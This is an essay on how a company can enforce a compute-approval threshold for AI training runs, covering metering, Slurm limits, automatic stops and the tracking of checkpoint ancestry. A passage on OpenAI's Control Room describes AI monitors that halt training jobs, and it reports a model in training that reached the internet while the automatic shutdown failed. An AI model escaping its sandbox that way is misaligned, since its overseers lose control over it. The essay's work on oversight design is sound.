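However, energy use is only a rough measure of the number of operations. Cankur and colleagues found that memory-limited jobs used more energy than arithmetic-limited jobs with similar GPU-hours, probably because moving data in and out of memory takes a lot of energy. An operator who used the same FLOP per joule for every job would therefore overestimate the operations performed by memory-limited jobs.

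In 2026, a researcher tested power estimates on a workstation with two of NVIDIA's older V100 GPUs. The estimator had no access to the training code and used only power draw, memory activity and the traffic between the two GPUs.

1. The researcher ran small training programs in 88 configurations, with different model sizes, context lengths and batch sizes.
2. Software read the power sensors twice a second and recorded the other two signals.
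3. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode supplied the true number of operations.
4. The researcher fitted the estimator to a random two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, then repeated this 200 times with different splits.

The best version, a small neural network, had a median error of 10.4%. A simple formula had a median error of 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. The median error more than doubled when the researcher built workloads to mislead the estimator.

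The median error was 10.4%, so the estimates for half of the configurations were further off than that. All the programs used the same number format and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time, so the test was fairly easy in those respects. An earlier test on a single-board computer had a mean error of only 4.5% across 21 configurations, which suggests that results on one kind of hardware may not carry over to another. I expect 1,024 H100s to be harder still, because they spend part of their time exchanging data over a network.

 

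### How the readings compare

The example job requires 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and with full recomputation its chips perform 5.6 × 10^23. By the time it finished, the meters would show very different totals:

| Meter | Who could misreport it | Interval | Total for the finished example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time × peak rate | Administrators | About 5 minutes in Slurm | 1.05 × 10^24 (BF16) or 2.1 × 10^24 (FP8) |
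| Tokens × FLOP per token | Anyone who can edit the training code | One step, about 4 seconds | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Activity counters × peak rate | Anyone with administrator rights on the nodes | 0.1 to 10 seconds | 5.6 × 10^23 (BF16) or 1.1 × 10^24 (FP8) |
| Power draw | Administrators, or whoever runs the power meters | Half a second | 5.0 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^23, if the error is 10.4% |

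The figures for activity counters assume that active tensor cores work at full capacity. A limit based on GPU time would stop the job before it finished, whichever peak rate the operator used. A limit based on the counters would let the job finish only if the operator knew that it ran in BF16. The token count is closest to what most rules count, but it is the easiest for the employee to change.

Erben and colleagues stress that none of these methods measures compute exactly, partly because drivers and compilers affect which operations a chip performs. They recommend that any rule allow a margin of error.

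### Why error matters more than delay

A job keeps computing between the moment it crosses the limit and the moment it stops. This overshoot is the job's speed multiplied by the delay. The example job performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so even long delays add little:

| Source of the excess | Extra compute | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second delay | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.0004% |
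| 5-minute delay | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.01% |
| 1-hour delay | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.15% |
| Meter reads 1% too low | 1 × 10^22 FLOP | 1% |
| Meter reads 10% too low | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 11% |

A meter that reads 10% too low lets the job train for about three extra days. An operator should therefore work on getting the FLOP per token or the number format right before shortening the interval between readings.

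Delay matters more for very large jobs. At the same utilization, a job on 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about seven hours, and a five-minute delay would add 1.2% to its compute.

To keep the true total below the threshold, the operator has to stop the job early enough to cover both problems:

trigger = threshold × (1 − largest expected underestimate) − speed × longest delay

If the meter might read 20% too low and stopping the job might take an hour, the trigger is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The longer job would reach it on day 23, while the original example job would finish without reaching it.

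### Stopping the job

With "safe" off, Slurm's own cap can kill a job without a timely warning. A separate metering program can stop the job more gently:

1. The metering program tells Slurm to send the job a warning signal.
2. The training program finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint.
3. The metering program waits for a fixed grace period.
4. If the job hasn't ended by then, Slurm kills it and releases the GPUs.

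The grace period has to be long enough to save the checkpoint, which includes the model and usually several extra numbers that the optimizer keeps for each parameter. A common setup stores about 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 1 terabyte for the example model. Slurm's default of 30 seconds would be enough only if the storage system could write more than 33 gigabytes per second. A grace period of 10 minutes is safer and adds compute equal to only 0.02% of the threshold. The program should also keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, because killing the job during the save would leave the new file unusable.

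If the training code doesn't respond to the warning signal, the team loses all training progress since the last regular checkpoint. With a checkpoint every hour, that is at most 1,024 GPU-hours, worth about $1,800 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume. With a checkpoint every 12 hours, the loss could reach $22,000. A company could require large jobs to respond to the signal and test this in a short trial.

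Slurm can also suspend a job, which pauses its processes and leaves them in memory. The job can then continue without reloading a checkpoint, but the model still fills the GPUs' memory, so other jobs can't make much use of them. Holding 1,024 H100s costs about $44,000 a day, so suspending a job makes sense only if a reviewer can decide within minutes. A long pause may also break the connections between the job's processes, causing it to crash when it resumes. For a review that takes days, it is better to save a checkpoint and end the job.

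### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has a central system, Control Room, that can stop research jobs quickly, although compute doesn't trigger it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers all research work in which a model generates output, including the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning.

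*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system blocks a job. Another AI model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests to run the model, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't.

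The refusal doesn't depend on the researchers' own code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores the results of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses requests from all the frontier-model jobs it covers.

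An automatic compute limit would stop any job that reached a set total. Control Room instead stops a job when a person or a monitor flags a safety or security concern, however little compute the job has used. It also blocks only a model's output. Pre-training, as in the example job, doesn't require the model to generate text, so a system like this might not stop it.

Stopping a job at its compute limit is also less urgent than stopping a model that is attacking other computers. In 35 seconds, the example job performs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, a negligible share of the threshold, but an attacking model could do serious damage in that time.

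A compute limit could still borrow two parts of the design. The stop should work without relying on the training code, and jobs shouldn't be able to run indefinitely if the meter fails. The operator could allow an hour to repair a broken meter, during which the job would use 0.15% of the threshold, and then stop the job if the meter is still broken.

Operators also need to test automatic stops, because they can fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). Operators can test a compute limit simply by giving a small job a very low limit and checking that the job stops.

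### Warnings before the limit

A team shouldn't learn that it needs approval on the day its job stops. The operator can project the total from the first day:

projected total = compute so far + current speed × time left

After one day, the longer job has performed 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP and has 39 days left, so its projected total is 1.4 × 10^24. The team can apply for approval four weeks before the job would cross the threshold. For the EU, Erben and colleagues similarly propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, instead of waiting until a model crosses the threshold.

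A projection can also catch jobs that a check at submission would miss, such as the original example job if it trains in FP8 at 41% of the FP8 peak for its full 14 days. After one day, the compute calculated from an accurate token count would be 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about twice what an operator who assumed BF16 would expect. The projected total would be just above the threshold.

Many of these warnings will be false alarms, because most jobs end well before their time limit. That is acceptable, since a warning is only a message and the job keeps running. The operator should repeat the projection every day, especially for reinforcement learning, where a job can speed up or the model's answers can grow longer.

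If a run has no planned end, the operator can instead calculate how many days remain before it reaches the trigger. Suppose a review takes five days and the trigger is 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The longer job performs 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP in five days, so the warning should go out by the time the job reaches about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, on day 18.

### The model that remains after a stop

Unlike a check before the job starts, metering lets a job train until it reaches the threshold. If the scheduler stops the longer job there, the model will already have trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, 79% of the planned amount. The last checkpoint contains a working model, which the employee could use, copy or train further. If the company wants a second person to agree before a very large run begins, the stop comes too late.

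When a run stops at the limit, the model has had no more training than the rule allows without approval, so the stop doesn't leave behind anything the rule was meant to prevent. The larger problem is the pressure on the reviewer to let the run continue. By day 29, the company has spent about $1.26 million on the run at the assumed rental price, and a refusal would seem to waste that money.

A lower trigger reduces both problems. At half the threshold, the longer job would stop on day 15, after 1.2 trillion tokens and about $630,000, and the example job could still finish. At a quarter of the threshold, the longer job would stop on day 8, but the example job would also stop, with about 40% of its training left. As the trigger gets lower, metering becomes more like an ordinary review before the job starts, with the same needless reviews.

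The company can also control access to the checkpoints. The job could save them to storage that the training program can use but the employee can't copy from, and once the job is stopped, nobody could load them without approval. The company has to set this up before the job starts, because otherwise the employee might copy a checkpoint before the job is stopped. Teams also need to test their models during training, so the company would have to let approved evaluation jobs read the checkpoints.

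When a new job loads a checkpoint, its compute meter should start at the amount already used to produce that checkpoint. If the meter started at zero, the team could use another full threshold's worth of compute before needing approval.

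## How should several jobs that train one model be added together?

The approval threshold applies to a whole training run, but the scheduler checks one job at a time. Suppose the example team trains its model on 3 trillion tokens by submitting three 14-day jobs instead of one 40-day job, with each resuming from the previous job's last checkpoint. At 40% utilization, a 14-day job performs 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so each would pass a check on its expected compute. The total is 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two jobs and crosses the threshold about 14 hours into the third.

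A cap on each job's GPU-hours doesn't prevent this. The strictest cap, 140,000 GPU-hours, allows 5.7 days on these GPUs, so the team could split the same run into seven jobs that each stay within the cap.

Any per-job threshold gives people a reason to split their work into smaller jobs, and many will split it for unrelated reasons. The usual solution is a cumulative budget, which counts earlier jobs along with the new one. The operator then has to decide which jobs share a budget.

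### Why one run becomes many jobs

Failures cause most interruptions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The other 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset.

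Smaller jobs fail less often, but estimates vary. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean about 36 failures in the 12-day example job. Erben and colleagues' failure rate for a much larger cluster implies about six for the same job.

If Slurm requeues a failed job itself, the job keeps its ID, and SchedMD describes a variable that counts the restarts. But the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models with 2 billion to 40 billion parameters on a system where the team had to submit a new job by hand after every error. Unless the team declares a dependency, nothing in such a submission links it to the failed job.

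Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data in three months, 17.3% of all recorded incidents. One model trained on 1,000 GPUs had 28 separate runs in 10 days. After a restart, engineers sometimes moved the training back a few steps to check that the new code gave exactly the same results as the old code.

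Other breaks are planned. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 in three stages, changed the data mix during pre-training, and then ran six rounds of post-training. A cluster's time limit on jobs, such as the University of Manchester's four-day maximum, can add more breaks.

Conversely, a single job may run several versions of a program, because ByteDance's engineers can replace the training code without giving up the machines. The configuration the operator checked at submission may therefore describe only the first version.

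### Tracking a session across restarts

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes cluster management software, shows how fragmented a run can be. It covers a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. Over 73 days, the cluster's logs recorded 224 training sessions that used more than one node, the longest of which lasted 9.3 days. Many of the sessions never began training, including 91 of the 104 that people started by hand.

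Lablup argues that cluster software should manage sessions instead of containers, the isolated packages in which programs run. A container disappears when its program fails, but a session stays tied to the checkpoints and the rest of the training state, so a restart continues the same work. Sessions are also a better unit for an approval check, because a restarted session doesn't look like a new model.

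However, a session may cover only part of a training run. The logs listed each automatic retry as a separate session, and Lablup reconstructed 12 chains of retries by grouping consecutive sessions with the same task name. This method is good enough for studying failures, but an approval check shouldn't depend on task names if employees can choose them.

The log also shows why an operator shouldn't add up time limits. If all 224 sessions had requested 14 days, their requests would have totaled 3,136 days in a 73-day period. One chain failed 30 times in a row, and charging it for 30 full requests would have used up any reasonable budget. Finished jobs should count only for what they used:

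total = compute already used + most that running jobs could still use + most that the new job could use

When the example team submits its third job, the first two have used 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the third could use another 4.9 × 10^23 at the expected speed. The total is 1.47 × 10^24, so the operator can hold the third job before it starts.

### Which jobs belong together

An operator can total compute by user, project account, period, or checkpoint ancestry. With checkpoint ancestry, a job's total includes the compute used to produce the weights it loads. The table applies each method to variations of the example, assuming 40% utilization. "Over" means the total exceeds the threshold.

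| Case | User | Account | Account, last 30 days | Ancestry | Actual compute per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee runs the three jobs in a row | Over | Over | Over | Over | 1.26 × 10^24 |
| Three colleagues run one job each | Under | Over | Over | Over | 1.26 × 10^24 |
| The third job uses another project's account | Over | Under | Under | Over | 1.26 × 10^24 |
| The same run takes 72 days on 512 GPUs | Over | Over | Under | Over | 1.26 × 10^24 |
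| One employee runs 21 unrelated experiments in 30 days | Over | Over | Over | Under | 5 × 10^22 |

Adding up compute by user suits a rule meant to stop one employee from acting alone. If three colleagues take turns launching the jobs, more than one person knows about the run, although none of them may have added up its total compute. The method works badly for an engineer who launches jobs for several teams, because compute for unrelated models then counts toward the same total.

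**Adding jobs by project account** can keep a run's jobs together when one employee takes over from another. The total is accurate if each account is used for only one model, but a research group may use one account for dozens of experiments. In the last row of the table, the group would need approval even though its largest model used only 5% of the threshold. A run can also change accounts halfway, for instance when a research team pre-trains a model and a product team continues the training.

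**Counting only jobs from a recent period** keeps old experiments from blocking new ones forever, but a slow enough run can stay under the limit indefinitely. The Salamandra team expected its 40-billion-parameter model to take about 215 days to train, so a 90-day window would never have covered more than 42% of the training.

### Group limits in Slurm

Slurm can cap total usage by user, account or quality of service (QOS). A limit on an account also covers the users and accounts below it. A user's limit can be set on an association, which is a combination of cluster, account, user and, optionally, partition. That limit covers only that combination, so an employee with access to three accounts could have three separate limits.

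Two group limits matter here:

- **GrpTRESMins** limits the total minutes of a resource, such as GPUs, that a group's past, present and future jobs can use.
- **GrpTRESRunMins** limits the minutes that the group's running jobs have left before they reach their time limits.

Ten days into the first 14-day job, the team has used 245,760 GPU-hours, which count toward GrpTRESMins. The remaining four days, or 98,304 GPU-hours, count toward GrpTRESRunMins. The second figure falls to zero when the job ends. GrpTRESRunMins can therefore stop a group from running several large jobs at once, but a cumulative budget that covers jobs run one after another needs GrpTRESMins.

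Suppose the operator sets GrpTRESMins to the equivalent of 702,000 GPU-hours, which matches the threshold if utilization is 40%. The first two jobs use 688,128 of those hours. With Slurm's "safe" setting on, the third job can't start because it requests more than what is left. With "safe" off, it runs for about 14 hours. Slurm then kills every running job in the group that uses GPUs, including any small experiments under the same account, so "safe" is the better choice here too.

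The budget also has to cover jobs that run at the same time. An operator should submit two small test jobs together and check that Slurm sets aside the first job's remaining time before starting the second.

#### Turning off decay

Slurm discounts old usage by default, so GrpTRESMins is unsuitable as a lifetime budget under the default settings. Slurm also uses these usage records to prioritize jobs, and the discount keeps a busy group from being held back forever. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives a default half-life of seven days for recorded usage and warns that hard limits have less effect when usage decays.

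For a group that uses the same GPUs all the time, the recorded usage levels off:

highest recorded usage = number of GPUs × half-life ÷ ln 2

With a seven-day half-life, the recorded usage of a team running continuously on 1,024 GPUs levels off at about 10.1 days' worth, or 248,000 GPU-hours. Even with "safe" on, the 702,000 GPU-hour budget would always have room for another 14-day job, so the team could keep training indefinitely.

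An operator can turn off decay for the whole cluster by setting the half-life to zero, but SchedMD's instructions then require resetting all usage to zero at regular intervals, from daily to yearly. With a yearly reset, a run that continued past 1 January would get a new budget. Turning off decay also changes how Slurm sets priorities for everyone.

The NoDecay flag avoids both problems. According to SchedMD, a QOS with this flag keeps its full usage total through decay and resets. The operator has to put the budget on the QOS itself. Yarom (2020), in *NoDecay on accounts (or on GrpTRESMins in general)*, tested jobs under such a QOS and found that the flag stopped decay in the QOS's total but not in the account's.

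Oliveira (2022), in *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, describes a site that works this way. Each account there corresponds to one project and has its own QOS with NoDecay and DenyOnLimit, and the site's usual priorities are unaffected. The third example job would still wait in the queue rather than be refused, though, because DenyOnLimit compares each job with the budget as if no other jobs existed.

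Once a reviewer approves more compute, an administrator can either raise the QOS's limit or reset its usage to zero. Raising the limit is better because it preserves the record of what the run has already used.

### Checkpoint ancestry

Of these methods, only checkpoint ancestry follows the model itself. It works whoever submits the job, whichever account pays, and however long the team waits between jobs. Slurm doesn't know which weights a program loads, so the company has to build the record separately:

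1. A run that starts from random weights begins with a total of zero.
2. Whenever the training program saves a checkpoint, it records the total compute so far and the jobs that contributed.
3. An employee who wants to continue from a checkpoint names it in the submission.
4. The submission plugin looks up the checkpoint's total and adds the most that the new job could use.
5. The storage system lets the job read only the checkpoint it named.

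Without the fifth step, the record depends on the employee's honesty, because a program could load different weights from the ones in the submission.

Counting by ancestry leaves out work that the team loses or abandons. Training lost in crashes makes little difference to the total. On the Korean cluster, Lablup found that 23 abnormal endings lost an average of 0.98 hours each, which together came to 1.7% of the 1,294 hours of training.

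Abandoned branches can be much larger. Li and colleagues explain that when a model suddenly gets worse during training, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and may restart from it several times to find the cause. If the example team trained for 14 days, went back to day 7 and repeated the second week, the final checkpoint's total would be 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the account's total would be 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The right figure depends on whether the company's rule counts discarded branches.

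#### Models with an approved ancestor

Several teams may build on one base model. Li and colleagues describe developers who try different post-training strategies on the same base and drop those that don't help quickly. If the total is meant to describe one model, each branch's total should include the base model's compute and its own, but not that of the other branches.

But if the base model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, every branch would be over the threshold from its first step. The company could instead count only the compute added since a reviewer last approved the model's training. Each branch could then use up to 10^24 FLOP before its next review. Ten branches could together use 10^25 FLOP, but no single model would get more than 10^24 FLOP of unapproved training.

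#### Merged models

A checkpoint can combine two or more earlier ones. Meta averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained Llama 3, and during post-training it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings.

Adding the parents' totals would count their shared history twice. Suppose a base model takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and two branches add 1.5 × 10^23 each. Each branch then has a total of 5.5 × 10^23, and the two totals sum to 1.1 × 10^24, which is above the threshold, although the jobs used only 7 × 10^23. The record should list the jobs that produced each checkpoint so the operator can count each job once.

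#### Weights without a record

Downloaded models have no record in the company's system. If the company counts only the compute its own employees add, it can start a downloaded model's total at zero. But someone could then mistake one of the company's own checkpoints for a downloaded model, or pass it off as one. The company could require employees to import downloaded models through a single service that creates the record, and send jobs that load any other unrecorded weights to a reviewer.

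Casper and colleagues see a similar gap in regulation. A developer could openly release a partly trained model, then build on it as if it were a publicly available resource from someone else. They suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released shortly before the new project, for example within six months. They also define a developer to include companies that formally work together, so that partners can't split one run and each stay below the threshold.

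#### Influence that doesn't pass through the weights

A student model that starts from random weights has no ancestors, even if it learned everything from a large teacher. If the teacher took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^23, a total by user or account could reach 1.1 × 10^24, but a total by ancestry would include only the student's 5 × 10^23.

The same goes for synthetic data. Models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data, and for part of it Meta sampled answers from the best checkpoint of the previous round. If the company's rule counts the compute used to generate data, each dataset needs a record of the jobs that generated it, and any job that trains on the dataset should include their compute in its total.

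## How should the estimates be combined into an approval decision?

For the example job, the three methods of judging compute lead to three different answers:

| | GPU-hour cap (compute ceiling) | Configuration estimate | Metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Number and type of GPUs, time limit | Model's dimensions, type of training, number of tokens | Readings from the running job |
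| What the operator has to trust | The scheduler's limits and the peak rate | The employee's description, and that the code follows it | The meter and the automatic stop |
| Direction of error | Too high | Either way, but too low if the employee leaves something out | Too high for GPU time; either way for token counts |
| When the answer arrives | At submission | At submission, if the employee supplies a configuration | During the run, and in full only at the end |
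| Verdict on the example job | Review: up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16 or 2.5 × 10^24 in FP8 | Clear: 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Not yet: nothing to measure at submission |

These answers are compatible because the job could exceed the threshold even though it should not need to and has not yet done so. Averaging the BF16 ceiling and the estimate would give about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is neither the most compute the job could use nor the amount it should need.

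Using the methods in sequence makes more sense. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies can start with a rough calculation from the hardware to narrow down which models need attention, then decide whether a more precise method is worthwhile. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that a crude measure should trigger only provisional requirements that take little effort to meet. They compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and become thorough only if it does. By the same logic, a company that calculates a high ceiling on a job's compute should ask the employee for a model configuration rather than refuse the job outright.

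### Setting a margin

A configuration estimate can be too low, so the operator should send some jobs to review even though their estimates are below the threshold. If the true total is always within a given margin of the estimate, this line catches every crossing:

review line = threshold ÷ (1 + margin)

With a 30% margin, the line is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, because a job with that estimate would reach the threshold if it used 30% more compute. The example job's estimate is well below the line, even with attention included.

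This margin leads to more needless reviews. A job that needs 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP might have an estimate of 7.7 × 10^23 and go to review, although it would use little more than half the threshold.

The operator also has to specify what the 30% is a percentage of. If estimates can be too low by 30% of the true total, a job that reaches the threshold might have an estimate of only 7.0 × 10^23, so the line has to be set at that value instead.

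#### Weighing the two errors

A company may not want to catch every possible crossing at any price. Suppose a missed crossing is *r* times as costly as a needless review. Reviewing a job is then worthwhile if:

chance of crossing > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

To convert this chance into a line, the operator has to know how the errors are distributed. The table assumes a bell curve, with 95% of true totals within the margin.

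| Cost of a missed crossing, in needless reviews | Review if the chance of crossing exceeds | Line with a 30% margin | Line with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 9% | 8.3 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.8 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 |

Under these assumptions, a line at 7.7 × 10^23 suits a company that would accept about 39 needless reviews to avoid one missed crossing. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the line by only 8%. Better estimates have a larger effect. At a ratio of 100, reducing the margin from 50% to 30% raises the line by 17%.

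The bell curve describes ordinary mistakes, such as a rough figure for attention, but not a team that changes its plans or an employee who lies. If the example team trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of three. To allow for this, the line would have to be at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the example job would need a review even if its team was honest and kept to the plan. The operator therefore needs a limit that applies while the job runs, rather than a margin, to guard against changed plans and false declarations.

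#### Learning the margin from past jobs

An operator who records each job's estimated and metered total compute can calculate the margin from past errors. Xu and colleagues set SafeWall's run-time buffers in a similar way, and an operator can make those buffers more or less cautious by choosing a different percentile of past errors.

However, SafeWall protects against jobs being killed before they finish, which can happen to a job of any size. An estimate can miss a threshold crossing only when a job is near or above the threshold, so the approval margin should be based on estimation errors for large jobs, even if the company has run only a few dozen such jobs.

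Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeWall's personal buffers may treat users unequally. Personal margins would be worse in an approval rule, because engineers who try unfamiliar designs would get more reviews, and an employee could earn a small margin with a series of accurate estimates, then submit a false one.

### The European Commission's procedure

The clearest existing model for combining an estimate with monitoring is in the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. They apply to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. The procedure has three steps:

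1. Before the large pre-training run begins, the provider estimates the total compute it will use for the model. The Commission reasons that the provider has to plan the run and allocate its hardware by then anyway.
2. If the estimate meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it, including any approximations.
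3. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider closely monitors its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It notifies the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or if it learns that it will.

The European Commission accepts a margin of 30% of the reported estimate because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training is complete. It still expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

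The procedure doesn't lower the threshold to allow for error. A provider with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify anyone yet, although the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 if it turned out 30% higher. The third step is meant to catch such a model later. This is reasonable for a notification, which is still useful if it arrives halfway through training. An internal approval rule needs a margin more, because approval is supposed to come before training starts.

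A provider that crosses the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can reverse a favorable decision if the facts change substantially or the information was misleading. An internal rule could copy this process. A team could argue that its job deserves an exemption, but the job would wait during the review, and the exemption would lapse if the team changed the job.

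### When the estimator is the person being checked

The Commission can rely on a provider's best judgment partly because it can punish a provider that abuses this trust. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

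Engineers, finance staff and lawyers at a provider may all see a large run's budget, so a false estimate from the provider would probably need several people's cooperation or silence. But an internal approval rule has to work when one employee designs the run, writes the configuration and fills in the form. If that employee wants to avoid review, documented assumptions don't prevent it, because the same person wrote them.

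On the other hand, a company runs the scheduler for its employees' jobs and can stop a job automatically, which the Commission can't do to a provider's job. The company can use the employee's own estimate to set the job's compute limit, without having to decide whether the employee is honest, because the job will stop early if the estimate was too low.

Documentation is still useful after a run, because a saved estimate lets an investigator distinguish a mistake from a false statement, and the prospect of an investigation deters some people. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and that they protect whistleblowers. A company could do both, but neither would stop a run before it starts.

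### A staged rule

With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the operator could apply the methods like this:

1. **Ceiling:** The operator adds the compute that earlier jobs in the same run have used to the most the new job could perform at the FP8 peak. If the total is below the threshold, the job starts without further questions.
2. **Estimate and budget:** Otherwise, the employee supplies a model configuration. If the estimate for the whole run is below 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the job starts with a metered budget, and the scheduler stops it when the budget runs out.
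3. **Approval:** All other jobs go to approvers, including those with no usable configuration and those that the operator can't meter.

The budget is 1.3 times the estimate or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, whichever is lower. The 1.3 multiplier gives the team the same 30% margin that is built into the review line. The 8 × 10^23 FLOP cap allows for a meter that reads up to 20% too low.

The budget has to cover the whole run, so a restarted job continues with whatever is left. If the team wants more, it submits a new estimate. The operator can grant the increase automatically if the new estimate is below the approval threshold, but should log every change. If a team requests three small increases in a week, the operator might ask why, even if each is permissible.

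#### Which meter enforces the budget

A token count matches the estimate best, but the employee could falsify it, so the operator can add a second limit based on the chips' activity counters. The cautious choice is to assume the job uses FP8 and stop it when the counters indicate 10^24 FLOP.

That limit would stop the example job on day 11, a little over a day before training would have finished. If the team had enough memory to turn recomputation off, the final reading would be about 8.4 × 10^23 and the job could finish.

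Alternatively, a colleague could confirm the number format from the saved copy of the code that the job will run. The operator could then use the BF16 rate, and the example job could finish. This takes less time than a full review, but the colleague could miss a deliberately hidden change of format. A company mainly worried about sabotage should use the FP8 rate for everyone and accept the extra reviews.

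### Three jobs

Suppose three teams submit jobs under this rule. The first wants 64 H100s for 10 days to test a new design. The second submits the example job. The third wants to train the example model on 1,024 H100s until it stops improving, with limits of 40 days and 3 trillion tokens.

| | Small job | Example job | Open-ended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in FP8 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
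| Configuration estimate | Not needed | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^24 |
| Decision | Start | Start with a budget of 5.5 × 10^23 | Send to approvers |

The small job could perform only 11% of the threshold, so it starts without a form.

The example job's compute budget covers about 1.3 trillion tokens. At the expected speed, the job would take almost 16 days to use that budget, so it finishes on day 12 without reaching the limit. If it runs in FP8 at 41% of the FP8 peak instead, an accurate token count would show the job reaching its budget on day 8, long before it could cross the threshold.

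If the employee understates the example job's size by half, the job's estimate is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and its budget is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. An accurate meter would stop the job after about 650 billion tokens, leaving the employee with a partly trained model. The employee would have to explain the discrepancy to get more compute.

The open-ended job goes to approvers because the rule uses its maximum number of tokens, not the number at which the team hopes to stop. The approvers can set a finite total or ask for a shorter first stage. If the team doesn't want to wait, it can lower the maximum to 1 trillion tokens and start under the same conditions as the example job. It would then need approval to exceed its budget only if the revised estimate for the whole run was above the threshold.

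That option lets a team begin a very large run without approval, and approvers may then be reluctant to stop it because of the money already spent. To limit this, the form can include a question about whether the team expects to continue beyond the first stage. If the team answers yes, the job can go to approvers at the start.

### Objections

#### The rule will burden researchers

Most researchers would never see the form, because only jobs above the FP8 cap of about 140,000 H100-hours need one. Renting that many hours would cost about $250,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assume. A few minutes of paperwork adds little to a job of that size, especially if a tool fills in most of the fields.

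The burden is heavier for a team that trains many large variants of one model. For a similar problem in regulation, the Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. A company can't copy this directly, because nobody knows before training which variant will be best. But approvers could review a planned set of variants together and approve one compute total for the set, with a limit on each variant.

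#### Urgent restarts can't wait for a reviewer

Suppose the example job crashes on the night of day 10, when it has used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the team asks for another four days. The FP8 ceiling for the whole run would be slightly above the threshold. But the estimate hasn't changed and about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of the budget remains, so the job can restart immediately without a reviewer.

A restart needs approval only if the team has also changed the plan in a way that raises the estimate enough to require it. In that case, the company could let an on-call colleague approve one more day of training. A day at the expected speed adds 3.5% of the threshold, and a second person has still agreed to the run. The on-call colleague shouldn't be able to renew the extension repeatedly, because temporary approvals would then replace the full approval.

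#### Approvers will agree to everything

This is the most serious objection, because no calculation can make a reviewer pay attention. The rule helps mainly by limiting the number of reviews. Erben and colleagues make the same argument for the EU. They would use the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can evaluate each one properly.

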